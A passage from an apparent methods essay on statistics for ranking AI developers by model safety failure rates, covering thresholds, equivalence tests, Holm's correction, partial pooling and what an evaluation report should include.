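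The evaluator can also decline to decide. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models on particular tasks, sorts them into those certainly in the top group, those certainly outside it and those still unresolved. If an evaluator requires 95% probability for either verdict on the 5% limit, A is below it, D is above it, and the other three are unresolved. E would need 39 more runs, for a total of 54 independent runs without a failure, to be judged below the limit. With an exact one-sided confidence bound and no prior, the total would be 59.

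The limit may also be relative. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe an analysis that looked for unusual hospitals by calculating the probability that each one's adjusted death rate was more than 50% above the median. An evaluator could apply the same rule to developers, but a relative limit cannot show whether the whole industry fails too often.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

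E and D do not differ significantly, but the 95% interval for the gap extends from E being 10 points lower than D to 13 points higher (author's calculation). The test had too few runs to show whether they are similar.

To claim that two developers are equally safe, an evaluator has to say how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the smallest gap that matters is two percentage points, the usual standard is that a 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −2 and 2. When both developers have a true failure rate of 5%, an evaluator needs about 2,000 independent runs per developer for an 80% chance of meeting this standard (author's calculation). The result would apply only to the models tested.

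Bosnjakovic found no meaningful differences between developers on three dimensions and describes this as "convergence, not as absence of evidence". On one of these dimensions, the developers' averages ranged only from 2.22 to 2.29 on the five-point scale, so the developers may well be similar. But failing to find a difference of 0.2 standard deviations does not rule one out, and with about three models per developer, the uncertainty could be considerable.

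With enough runs, even trivial differences between models become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a chosen margin, such as two percentage points, so that a ranking separates only models whose differences matter in practice.

### Multiple comparisons and pooling

Five developers form ten pairs. If all five are identical and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%. Holm's method brings this down to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

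Developers A to D form six pairs. Without correction for multiple comparisons, three pairs differ significantly: A and D (p = 0.001), A and B (p = 0.03), and C and D (p = 0.046). With Holm's method, only A and D differ significantly, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.03, is above its cutoff of 0.01 (author's calculation).

Gelman and colleagues have argued that multilevel models usually make corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because partial pooling moves the estimates closer together. If two developers have equally precise data and each pooled estimate gives weight w to the developer's own rate, pooling multiplies the difference by w but its standard error only by √w. With w = 0.5, a difference of 2.5 standard errors becomes one of about 1.8. When developers vary little, w is small and few pairs look different. Pooling changes little when developers vary a lot, but most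 of the differences are then real.

The argument is sound if τ is well estimated, which is rare with few developers. With τ at its estimate of 1.7 points, A and D differ clearly and the difference between A and B is borderline. At the lower end of the interval for τ, 0.5 points, no pair differs significantly. At the upper end, 7.4 points, three pairs do, as they did without any correction (author's calculation). An evaluator who relies on pooling should therefore use the whole posterior for τ rather than a single estimate.

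Pooling across developers also doesn't correct for choices made outside the statistical model. If an evaluator tests ten categories of harm and reports only the one with the largest gap, the estimate will exaggerate that gap unless the model also pools across categories. Bosnjakovic applied Holm's method within each dimension but not across the 18. If developers were identical and the tests were otherwise valid, about one of the 18 dimensions would produce a false positive, far too few to explain 79 differences. The clustering of answers within AI models is a bigger problem.

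Correcting for multiple comparisons is most useful when an evaluator searches many pairs for differences. A single comparison chosen in advance does not need it. Even with correction, the evaluator has to decide which question matters.

### What to report

Readers should be able to repeat the analysis with a different prior or set of models. The table lists what they need for this, filled in for the five-developer illustration.

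| Item | Entry for developers A to E |
|---|---|
| Question | How often the tested models fail on new prompts of this kind; no claim about future models or a sixth developer |
| Counts for each model | Failures, runs and distinct prompts. Only developer totals are available here, so τ cannot be separated from ω |
| Raw and pooled rates | For E, 0% raw and 3.6% pooled (0.5% to 9.9%), with 27% of the weight on its own runs |
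| Interval for τ | 0.5 to 7.4 points, with an estimate of 1.7, from A to D |
| Prior and alternatives | Mean of 5%, worth 40 runs; E's estimate is 1.1% if the prior is worth four runs and 4.8% if it is worth 400 |
| Results with each developer left out | The estimate of τ ranges from 1.0 point without D to 2.1 without B |
| Results with each model left out | Impossible without counts for each model |
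| Missing tests | Why E has only 15 runs, which models were not tested, and how many runs have no score |

The author estimated τ with each developer left out in turn. Removing developer D alone lowers the estimate by about 40%. The evaluator should run the same check on every main conclusion and name any model or developer whose removal changes it.

A report that ranks developers should give the probability of each rank or a confidence set alongside the ranking. It should also name the judge, the harness and the test dates, since any of these can change a developer's position.
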